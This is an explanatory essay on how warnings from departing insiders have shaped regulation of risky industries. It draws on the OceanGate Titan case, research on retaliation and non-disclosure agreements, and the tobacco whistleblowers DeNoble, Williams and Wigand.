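# How departing insiders' warnings have shaped the regulation of risky industries

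## What is a departing insider's warning, and how can it change regulation?

A departing insider's warning is a disclosure of danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation by someone who is leaving or has left. Such warnings matter most where a fault can injure or kill people and where the company knows far more about its product than any government inspector does. Former employees have warned about cigarettes, medicines, nuclear reactors and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have sometimes changed the rules after a warning, though the warning did not necessarily cause the change.

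The case of the submersible Titan illustrates most of the difficulties with insiders' warnings. In January 2018 David Lochridge, director of marine operations at the US company OceanGate, reported flaws in the carbon-fibre hull of Titan, which the company was building to reach the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fired him within days, according to his testimony in Good Morning America's *Titan implosion*. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, which also handles retaliation complaints from workers who report hazards. OceanGate then sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and he withdrew the complaint, citing the "emotional toll" of the legal fight, according to CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion*. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on a dive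 to the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Two years later, investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable and listed an ineffective whistleblower process among the contributing factors, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025).

### Insiders and whistleblowers

An insider is someone who has non-public knowledge of an organisation's conduct or products through a current or former job. A departing insider discloses some of that knowledge on or after leaving, whether they resigned, retired or were dismissed. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The last two categories overlap, but an engineer who reports a danger to a regulator and stays in the job is a whistleblower and not a departing insider.

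Scholars usually define whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. This definition comes from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management researchers Near and Miceli. In their account, a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous product is not a whistleblower. Scholars disagreed at the time about whether a complaint made inside the company counts. Near and Miceli included internal complaints, partly because nobody had yet studied whether internal and external reports differ.

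The word "illegitimate" matters in risky industries because a new product can be dangerous but lawful. Some US statutes therefore protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger" even if the employer has broken no law.

*Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes another definition, which is narrower in one respect because it requires the person to release non-public information. An engineer who resigns and argues from published facts that a reactor is unsafe gives the regulator a warning based on expert judgement, but doesn't meet this requirement. Handing over unpublished test results would meet it. The regulator can check those results, which makes them more useful to it than the engineer's judgement, although the public may find the judgement more stirring.

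Outsiders sometimes expose companies too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined thirty cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90% were insiders. The two definite outsiders were Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, a law clerk who investigated polluted groundwater in California.

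### Four forms of disclosure

In a public resignation, a person leaves and announces why. Three nuclear engineers did this in February 1976, when they quit General Electric together and, as Time reported, called in the press. A public resignation attracts attention because the speaker has visibly given something up, but it may contain very little that anyone can verify.

Testimony is a statement to a court, a legislature or an official inquiry, usually under oath. Questioners can press for dates and names, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. A subpoena, a legal order to testify, can also give a former employee some protection against a confidentiality contract. Jeffrey Wigand, once a research executive at a cigarette maker, gave such testimony in 1995. But somebody has to convene the proceeding, and that can happen too late to prevent harm. In September 2024, more than a year after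 the passengers died, Lochridge and other former OceanGate employees told a two-week Coast Guard hearing that the company put profit over safety and silenced its critics. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the investigators' findings matched their accounts.

When an insider leaks documents, people argue less about the witness's memory and motives and more about the organisation's own records. Daniel Ellsberg, a former government consultant, gave The New York Times classified papers on US strategy in Vietnam, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified blocking their publication. But a leaker chooses which documents to copy, so a regulator still has to find out what the organisation's other records contain.

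The recipient of a confidential tip knows who the source is but keeps the name secret, whereas a fully anonymous source is unknown even to the recipient. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, gave Washington Post reporters confidential tips about illegal activity in the Nixon administration. EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists him beside Ellsberg among whistleblowers who changed history. Felt was still in his post, and secrecy matters most to people in that position. Confidential tips are also the hardest form to study. Beri and Baker found that only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, but they attribute the low figure to their method, since a list of famous whistleblowers will leave out most of those who stayed hidden.

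Many people give more than one form of warning, and they tend to go outside the organisation with later ones. Half of the thirty whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside. The General Electric engineers appeared before a congressional committee about two weeks after they resigned, according to The Michigan Daily's *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976). Lochridge filed a federal complaint within weeks of his internal report, but did not testify in public until more than six years later.

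### Exit and voice

Researchers usually discuss these choices in terms the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in a 1970 book on how people respond when a company, public service or state gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists had paid attention mostly to exit, because competition works through it.

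In his essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which revisits his earlier book of the same name, Hirschman (1980) decided that his case for voice had been too timid. One reason was that a complaint can give details, while silent exit has a "bareness and blankness". If an engineer leaves without explanation, neither the managers nor the regulator can tell whether the reason was money, family or boredom. Hirschman argued that detail matters especially when producers do not yet understand how to make their product well, because they then need to learn what is wrong as much as that something is wrong.

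Hirschman also thought that the kind of defect affects how people respond. If a food starts to taste worse, customers switch brands; if it becomes a health hazard, some of them protest. He reasoned that people can find striving for a public good rewarding in itself, so that the effort of speaking up stops feeling like a burden. But everyone benefits from a safer product no matter who complains, so each person also has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Hirschman did not claim to know in advance which motive would be stronger. His examples here are mostly customers, shareholders and citizens, who risk much less by complaining than an employee does.

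Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice, in contrast to exit. A public resignation is both. Leaving shows that the speaker was willing to give up a job over the opinion, and the statement explains why they left. But a person who has left can no longer threaten to leave or take part in the organization's decisions.

The career penalty for resigning in protest is best documented for government officials. Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband collected resignations from senior posts in the United States and Britain since 1900 and asked whether officials who explained their dissent fared differently from those who left quietly. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017), a commentary on a legal news site, concludes from their book that anyone hoping to work again at a high level in Washington should not resign in protest. The book is decades old, and what holds for cabinet members may not hold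 for reactor engineers. But if insiders in industry face the same penalty, public resignations will be rare, and listeners will have some reason to think the speaker sincere, though a sincere speaker can still be wrong about the hazard.

### What leaving changes

An employer can no longer fire someone who has left, but it can still have leverage over them. A non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing the employer's confidential information, normally outlasts the job. So can a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the employer even with public information. Part of the person's pay may be equity, meaning shares or options that the company has promised but the person cannot yet sell. A future employer may ask the old one for a reference. A company can also sue a former employee as readily as a current one. OceanGate had already fired Lochridge when he went to OSHA. It sued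 him afterwards, and he gave the strain of litigation as his reason for withdrawing his complaint.

Leaving may even weaken a person's position in one way. Near and Miceli argue that an organisation is more likely to punish or discredit a whistleblower when it does not depend on them. For example, a company has less to lose by attacking an engineer whose replacement has already started than by attacking the only engineer who understands a critical system.

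Departing insiders also lose access to new information, so their knowledge gradually becomes outdated. Lochridge's 2018 complaint concerned Titan's first hull. About a year after the craft was built, OceanGate found damage to its carbon-fibre cylinder, and it rebuilt the submersible between 2020 and 2021, according to The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion*. The most telling evidence came from the 2022 expedition, when Coast Guard investigators found that Titan's monitoring system had recorded data OceanGate should have analysed and acted on. Lochridge could not have reported those data because he had left four years earlier. A former employee can tell an agency where to look, but the agency needs current staff or the legal power to demand records to learn the product's present state.

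### From warning to regulation

Between a warning and a change in the law lie up to five steps.

1. **Attention.** A regulator, legislator, court or journalist takes the warning seriously enough to ask about it.
2. **Investigation.** Someone with the power to demand documents, inspect equipment or question witnesses tests the claim.
3. **Enforcement.** An agency applies the law as it stands, for instance with a fine, a recall or an order to stop.
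4. **New rule.** The regulator writes a binding requirement under powers that it already has.
5. **New statute.** The legislature passes a law, which may give the regulator powers that it lacked.

The steps usually happen in this order, but they don't have to. A legislature can hold hearings and pass a statute even if no agency has punished anyone. If a danger breaks no existing law, enforcement is impossible, and only a new rule or statute can address the danger. Enforcement may also correct only one company, while a rule binds its competitors too.

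A warning can complete one step and stall before the next because different people control the steps and need different things, such as a story for a journalist or jurisdiction for an investigator. Lochridge's complaint stalled over jurisdiction. As of 23 February 2018, an OSHA investigator was still researching whether any law the agency enforced would cover his case, according to an email the investigator sent him (OSHA, 2018). The most likely one was the Seaman's Protection Act, which protects maritime workers who report safety problems, but it would apply only if he counted as a "seaman". His safety allegations also went to the Coast Guard, so two federal agencies had the warning more than five years before the implosion. The Coast Guard's investigators later found that OSHA had not conducted a timely investigation and that the agencies had coordinated poorly, as Hawkinson (2025) reported.

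The deaths restarted the process, and after a two-year inquiry the investigators made 17 recommendations. Among them were that federal requirements cover all submersibles on scientific or commercial dives and that OSHA and the Coast Guard sign a new agreement on whistleblower cases. The recommendations were not binding and went to the Commandant of the Coast Guard for a decision. In June 2026, three years after the implosion, Canada's Transportation Safety Board was still calling for better oversight of such craft.

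### Testing whether the warning caused the change

It is easy to establish that someone gave a warning and that a rule changed later. Whether the warning caused the change is a separate claim, and it needs its own evidence. Four questions help to settle it in any industry:

- What did the regulator know before?
- What did the insider add?
- What else was happening at the time?
- Which decision cites the disclosure?

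OceanGate operated outside the established deep-sea protocols, so regulators learned little about Titan's hull through routine oversight. Lochridge added a first-hand account of its flaws and of the company's testing plans. But the implosion killed five people and drew worldwide coverage, which alone would probably have led to an inquiry and calls for stricter rules. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page lists his OSHA file among the exhibits, and the documents link him most clearly to one recommendation, a proposed agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA. It responds directly to what happened to his complaint, and it is hard to see where it would have come from without him. The proposals on documentation and dive plans address failures that investigators could have established from the wreck and the company's records.

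It is harder to say what would have happened if OSHA had acted in 2018. Lochridge testified that an investigation might have prevented the tragedy (Fortune, 2024), and the Coast Guard's investigators thought that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic plans. But the investigators also reported that the chief executive, Stockton Rush, ignored warnings about hull damage in 2022, so an inquiry alone might not have stopped him. An order to stop diving would have been more likely to do so.

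Official citations can overstate or understate an insider's influence. A document that names the disclosure is the best evidence a historian can hope for. In a 1976 letter to a congressman, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US reactor regulator, listed a staff report on the technical issues that the General Electric engineers had raised. Such a document proves that officials examined the warning, but not that they changed a rule because of it. An agency may also cite a famous witness to support something it had already decided to do. Conversely, a regulator protecting a confidential source may leave the decisive tip out of its published reasons, which hides the insider's part in the change.

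A count of well-known cases also cannot show how often warnings work. Beri and Baker acknowledge that all thirty of their whistleblowers got a report through, because reports that led nowhere, and dangers that nobody reported, seldom become public. If Titan had not imploded, Lochridge's complaint would very likely have remained unknown to the public too.

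## What stops employees from voicing safety concerns?

Employees often know about a problem at work but don't tell anyone who could fix it. For a 2003 study, the management researchers Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees and found that 85% had kept quiet about a concern, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The concerns ranged from clumsy workflows to ethics, so the figure doesn't measure how often people stay silent about life-threatening hazards.

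In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used that term for the widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and looked for its causes more in the organisation than in individual timidity. Colleagues interpret what they see together and can come to share the view that speaking up is unwise, which newcomers may adopt without testing it. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a plainer account of the same work, they wrote that employees tend to expect that speaking up will get them punished and make no difference. They cited a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

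Both expectations are often correct, to judge by what has happened to people who did speak.

### Retaliation

Employers can punish employees who report problems without firing them. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they traced from 17 federal cases that drug makers settled between January 2001 and March 2009. The interviewees had brought qui tam suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Twenty-two had worked for the accused company, and 18 of these insiders said the company had pressured them after they complained. Five reported losing their jobs, five blacklisting and five direct intimidation. Other punishments were harder to prove. One person's managers assigned them more difficult doctors in more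 distant areas. Such changes could make sales targets impossible to meet, which gave the company a pretext for dismissal.

Punishment also affects the people who see it. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a specialist who said that some employers want others to see it. Another specialist thought employees may expect some trouble in their current job but fear blacklisting more, because it can keep them out of their whole field.

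Beri and Baker tried to measure how often whistleblowers face retaliation and career damage. They drew thirty cases from lists on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic sources. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and nearly three-quarters are American. Whistleblowers met retaliation in 57–67% of cases, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged careers in 43–57% of cases, made little or no difference in 23–40% and helped in 17–30%. Four people (13%) sought anonymity, and all obtained it, but two later lost it.

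The figures are ranges because the record has gaps. The lower figure counts only cases with clear evidence, and the upper figure adds every unclear case. The gaps are largest for possible deterrents, because it is harder to find out what nearly stopped someone from speaking up than what motivated them.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
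| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Distrust that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7–17% |

The 40–83% range allows for missing facts about these thirty people, but not for the small size of the sample or the way the researchers chose it, so it isn't a margin of error for whistleblowers in general. Famous cases probably exaggerate the punishments, since death threats attract more publicity than job transfers. They probably also understate the deterrents, because the lists leave out people who were too afraid to speak. These errors are in opposite directions, and the data don't show how large either one is.

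*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, covers a larger sample of up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act, the US law behind the drug company suits. According to the employees' own lawsuits, firms fired more than a third of them, harassed about 16%, threatened about 10% and demoted about 6%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Fame therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the retaliation rate among the thirty, although people suing their employer have a reason to allege mistreatment.

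None of these figures proves that the fear of retaliation keeps other people quiet. To test that, researchers need a change that makes retaliation less costly to employees without making workplaces more dangerous. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which soften the loss of a job. After the increases, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. Violations and penalties also rose, so the additional complaints were not baseless. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. An earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely removed the risk of job loss would raise complaints by 36.9%. That estimate extrapolates from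 partial compensation for job loss to complete protection against it, so I would not rely on it heavily. The direction of the effect is better supported. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially after states forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation.

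### Contracts

Employees who have signed a non-disclosure agreement risk a lawsuit as well as their job if they speak up. Such contracts exist to protect trade secrets, but many go much further. The Weinstein Company, a film producer, barred an employee from sharing any non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes that contract and cites a survey in which non-disclosure agreements covered 57% of the US workforce, ranging from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Some companies also ask employees to promise silence when they leave, as OpenAI did in agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk.

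A contract can keep employees from reporting safety concerns even if no court would enforce it. Most of the specialists who spoke to GAO said that vague or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports, because employees may not know that the law allows them to go to the government anyway. Employees may have to pay a lawyer to find out what the law allows.

In 2019 and 2020, new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin and colleagues examined millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. They compared reviews before and after the laws, in industries that use the agreements heavily and in those that use them less, and then made the same comparison in other states. This largely rules out a national change in mood, which would have affected reviews in the other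 states too. In the version of the study published in 2026, average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote more about the drawbacks of their workplace but no more about its good points. They also became less likely to hide details about themselves.

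The evidence on reports to regulators is less settled than the evidence on reviews. In the 2022 draft, sexual harassment complaints to the federal equal employment agency rose by 26%. OSHA inspections made in response to complaints rose by an estimated 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the pandemic had also given workers new reasons to complain. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, did find a significant increase in OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), offers further support, finding that workplace safety improved after states limited the agreements. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, by Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), found that press coverage of the affected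 firms increased and became more negative, especially on legal issues and social responsibility.

These studies offer limited evidence about dangerous technology, for two reasons. The three state laws also banned retaliation, so researchers cannot attribute the whole effect to the contracts. And the laws still protected trade secrets, which might well include an engineer's unpublished test results, so they may have made it easier to complain about a bullying manager without making it any easier to disclose those results.

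Companies can also sue people who speak out, as OceanGate did to Lochridge. Some US states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts quickly dismiss lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that injury rates fell at workplaces in states that adopted these laws, compared with the same firms' workplaces elsewhere.

### Money at stake

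An employee who speaks up may lose a salary, future promotions and unvested shares. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers, 22 of them pharmaceutical industry insiders. At least eight of the insiders described devastating financial consequences. One could not find work and lost two houses, his cars and his retirement savings. Their lawsuits took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, and afterwards only two of the insiders still worked in the industry. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and migraine, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict.

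Everyone in that study eventually won money, from $100,000 to $42 million after fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought their share was small for the time and damage involved. The researchers did not interview people whose suits failed, who probably fared worse.

The average loss may be smaller. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with similar employees of the same firms and estimated that the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3–8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500, up to ten years after the lawsuit. But they inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would have missed the losses of anyone who earned less but did not move. In a smaller group of 89 people with online career profiles, 52% found a next job that was as good as the old one or better. Ordinary staff suffered most of the losses, while middle and senior managers seem to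 have been largely unharmed. This fits Near and Miceli's argument that organisations are more willing to punish people they do not depend on.

Money can also discourage or encourage reporting. Four insiders in the drug company cases said that their company had tried to keep them quiet with promotions, bribes or other inducements. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that whistleblowers filed more suits when appeals courts made rewards under the False Claims Act more generous.

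### Loyalty to colleagues

Employees who report a hazard usually implicate people they know, and those people may stop talking to them. One insider told Kesselheim and colleagues that after the complaint "nobody spoke to me". In the thirty cases that Beri and Baker studied, loss of social standing was clearly a deterrent slightly more often than fear of retaliation. Worry about harming the organisation was rare, but it may be much more common among employees who stayed silent, since the most loyal would be the least likely to appear in a study of whistleblowers.

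Newcomers seem to find it easier to object. Sixteen of the 22 pharmaceutical insiders noticed the misconduct after joining the company or moving to a new position there. Many of those who said they acted from a sense of justice were recent arrivals who felt like outsiders. Longer-serving colleagues may have come to regard the practice as normal, or they may have had more friendships to lose, but the interviews don't show which.

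Loyal employees may still raise concerns. Eighteen of the 22 insiders first tried to settle the matter within the company, by going to their superiors, filing an internal complaint or both. That gave the company a chance to correct itself, but it also later exposed some of them. Although courts keep the early stages of a qui tam suit secret, a person who had already complained internally was an obvious suspect.

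### Doubt that anyone will act

In the 2003 interviews, the third most common reason for silence was the belief that raising an issue would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. Employees who believe this often have good reason. Dey and colleagues found from the lawsuits that firms typically ignored the problem a whistleblower raised. Firms opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10%. Of the 22 pharmaceutical insiders, 12 said their superiors had dismissed the complaint and told them to do as instructed. All these cases ended in litigation, so they leave out companies that listened and fixed the fault.

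Doubt about regulators also discourages employees from speaking up. An employee cannot easily see whether an agency investigates tips, and an investigation may stay confidential for years. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unsure whether a regulator will investigate a tip, or don't know that it has a whistleblowing programme. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to address both problems.

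### Partial knowledge

In a large company, one person may see a bad test result while another team knows whether anyone repaired the fault. The first person has to choose between reporting something that may be out of date and asking questions that could attract attention. They may also be tempted to assume that someone more senior knows all the facts. One of the pharmaceutical whistleblowers advised others to have "200% certainty" before acting, but few employees will ever be that certain.

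In the famous cases that Beri and Baker studied, at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. The typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees, most of whom must have known far less. But an employee who knows only a fragment may have exactly the information an investigator lacks, and employees who wait until they are certain would keep that information from the investigator.

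### Uncertainty whether a hazard counts as wrongdoing

Even an employee who understands a danger may not know whether the conduct behind it breaks a rule. Companies told four of the pharmaceutical insiders that the conduct was legal. One whistleblower had regarded it as "only technically illegal" and compared it to driving slightly over the speed limit, and his colleagues tolerated it for roughly the same reason.

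Employees may hesitate to voice a concern if they are unsure whether the law would protect them. US whistleblower laws generally protect reports to government authorities rather than to the press, and many cover only certain industries or kinds of disclosure, as GAO notes. Employees who make an honest and reasonable mistake about the law may still be protected, but this can reassure only those who know it. New technologies make it harder to judge whether a concern is well founded. Beri and Baker point out that someone helping to build an AI system may struggle to establish, before its release, whether there is reasonable cause to think it high-risk.

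### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how the fear of punishment and the doubt about results combine. Suppose an employee thinks that a report carries a 60% chance of losing $500,000 in pay, shares and future earnings. The expected loss is 0.6 × $500,000 = $300,000. Suppose also that the report has a 10% chance of producing action. If the employee weighs only these things, speaking is worthwhile when

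chance of action × value of success > expected loss.

Suppose an employee expects to lose $300,000 by reporting a hazard and sees a 10% chance that the report will lead to action. To justify reporting, the employee must value success at more than $300,000 ÷ 0.1 = $3 million. Halving the expected loss would halve this threshold, as would doubling the chance of action. If the chance of action rises to 40%, the threshold falls to $750,000, even though the expected loss is unchanged. An agency that cannot prevent retaliation can therefore still encourage reports by investigating them.

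These numbers are invented. A senior engineer with unvested shares could lose $500,000, but that is far above the average loss that Dey and colleagues estimated. With a 10% chance of success, a $3 million reward, the median in the drug company study, would exactly cover the expected loss. But the False Claims Act pays a share of money recovered for the government, so someone who reports a lethal design flaw that hasn't cost the government anything would receive nothing under it.

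The calculation also treats a 60% chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of $300,000, although most people with a mortgage would not see them as equivalent. It leaves out illness and broken marriages, as well as the risks of staying silent. Five of the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers spoke partly because they feared taking the blame themselves. The two probabilities are also guesses, and an employee may have no good way to improve them.

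The biggest omission from this cost-benefit calculation is moral motives. According to Beri and Baker, at least 87% of the thirty whistleblowers appeared to have one, often mixed with other motives, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Some moral motives can be included in the calculation as a very high value placed on success. One pharmaceutical whistleblower doubted that he or she would have been so brave over a cream for diaper rash, but "didn't want to be responsible for somebody dying". A sense of duty fits less well, because a person who feels obliged to report a danger may do so however small the chance that anyone will act. All 26 whistleblowers interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues said that the financial reward had not motivated them to join the suit. The researchers acknowledged that people like to give that sort of answer, but only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit,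 and 22 still thought that what they did had been important.

Employees who spoke up are a poor basis for judging the conscience of colleagues who stayed silent. Whistleblowers who cited their own integrity said that most of their colleagues had been unwilling, for personal or family reasons, to risk their jobs.

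## How did former tobacco insiders change the regulation of cigarettes?

By the early 1990s almost all scientists and doctors agreed that nicotine was addictive, yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not regulate cigarettes. Federal law defines a drug as an article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The FDA therefore believed it had to prove what cigarette makers intended as well as what nicotine did to smokers, as its commissioner, David Kessler, explained in CancerNetwork's *Dr. Kessler Corrects Misapprehension FDA Cannot Regulate Tobacco Products*. The companies maintained that nicotine was in cigarettes for flavour.

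When a colleague first suggested taking on the tobacco industry, Kessler "looked at him as if he were crazy", he recalled in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004), his sworn testimony for a later lawsuit. A small working group nevertheless gathered evidence through 1992 and 1993, starting with patents. Some covered ways to add nicotine to filters, paper and tobacco. One covered a way to make high levels of nicotine less harsh, which suggests that nicotine was not there just for flavour. On 25 February 1994 Kessler wrote to a coalition of health groups that a strict application of the drug laws could take many cigarettes off the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Shift, FDA Says It Could Classify Nicotine as a Drug*. The formal investigation began three days later.

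The FDA's own measurements added to the suspicion. An executive of the cigarette maker Lorillard told Congress that nicotine levels had fallen in parallel with tar, but government data showed that average nicotine had risen since 1982 while tar had fallen. An FDA laboratory also found that the lightest version of Merit, a Philip Morris brand, had the highest nicotine concentration, at 1.99%, compared with 1.67% in the light version and 1.46% in the regular one. Someone was evidently controlling nicotine levels, but chemical tests could not show why. The FDA needed the companies' research, internal papers or former employees to find out.

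### The rat laboratory at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to set up an animal laboratory. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*, he says the company wanted a chemical relative of nicotine that would keep its rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart and blood vessels. The programme was based on the premise that people smoke mainly for the effect on the brain, and this premise was at least as useful to the FDA as any result from the rat experiments. DeNoble never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it.

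DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele tested whether rats would press a lever for nicotine. Each rat had a tube in a vein and two levers, one that delivered a dose and one that did nothing. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage the animals, which made it hard to tell whether they wanted the nicotine or the food. DeNoble and Mele used no food and gave each dose over three to four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. The rats kept pressing the lever that delivered nicotine. Some were then given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and stopped taking nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the brain, continued to take it. The rats were therefore responding to nicotine's effects in the brain.

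The experiments did not prove that nicotine is addictive. They involved only 18 rats, which worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine, and in other tests the animals' behaviour did not change when the researchers took nicotine away. DeNoble wrote memos warning managers that a drug can be rewarding without being addictive. But government scientists used the same procedure to screen drugs for abuse potential. DeNoble mentioned this to a senior company lawyer who was touring the laboratory in November 1983, and the lawyer replied, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!"

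The journal Psychopharmacology had accepted the paper, but in July 1983 managers at Philip Morris told DeNoble to withdraw it. On 5 April 1984 they closed the laboratory, ordered him to kill the animals and explained that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He soon found another job, but his confidentiality agreement had no end date. After he and Mele presented some of their findings at conferences in 1986, a Philip Morris lawyer sent two warning letters, the second threatening action over any further breach. DeNoble withdrew the paper again, and no journal has published it.

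FDA investigators contacted DeNoble in about February 1994. He told them about the secrecy agreement, but still met congressional staff in March and Kessler in early April. The journal's editor gave the FDA information confirming that Philip Morris was behind the paper's withdrawal. On 31 March Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, released the study. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results. According to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*, the company said it had let DeNoble publish other work on nicotine, but would not comment on this paper.

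On 14 April the heads of seven tobacco companies testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that subcommittee members now knew unpublished research existed, and that the executives, under pressure, reluctantly agreed to hand over all their animal studies and the related internal memos. DeNoble and Mele testified two weeks later, after they had been freed from the confidentiality agreement. SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble* credits Congress with their release.

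### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, and never worked for a tobacco company. The firm was reviewing internal documents from Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker owned by British American Tobacco, and Williams secretly copied thousands of pages. The copies reached Congress and the press in May 1994. Kessler considered them the first large collection of industry documents to surface in many years.

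The papers covered several decades and included many memos by lawyers. In one from the 1960s, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." A proposal for a public relations campaign contained the line "Doubt is our product." Kessler testified that he did not know where the evidence would lead in the first months of the inquiry, and that it became substantially stronger when he read such statements in May 1994. The general counsel's memo was harder to dispute than DeNoble's account of what Philip Morris scientists had been looking for.

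Brown & Williamson regarded the papers as stolen and went to court to recover them. It subpoenaed two congressmen, one of them Henry Waxman, but federal courts in Washington refused to enforce the subpoenas because the Constitution protects the work of legislators. Another set of the papers had reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, and in 1995 a state court refused to order the university to return it. That July, Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in a series of articles in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association.

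In *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025), three public health researchers treat this first study of industry documents as a turning point. They write that the revelations helped start negotiations in 1996 for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty and led to its Article 5.3, which obliges governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. If they are right, the paralegal's copies had their most lasting legal effect outside the United States, which by 2009 had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

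### Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's vice president for research and development from December 1988 to March 1993, according to the *Biography* on his website. He told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that he had objected to coumarin, a sweet-tasting additive that caused liver tumours in mice. The company's president refused to remove it because sales would suffer. In 1993 the president became chief executive and fired him. Wigand then signed a confidentiality agreement in exchange for benefits that included health insurance for his daughter, who had spina bifida, so breaking the agreement would have put her treatment at risk.

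At first he complied with the agreement, even telling the company when congressional staff contacted him, as it required. He then received two anonymous death threats against his children in April 1994, and he never honoured the agreement again.

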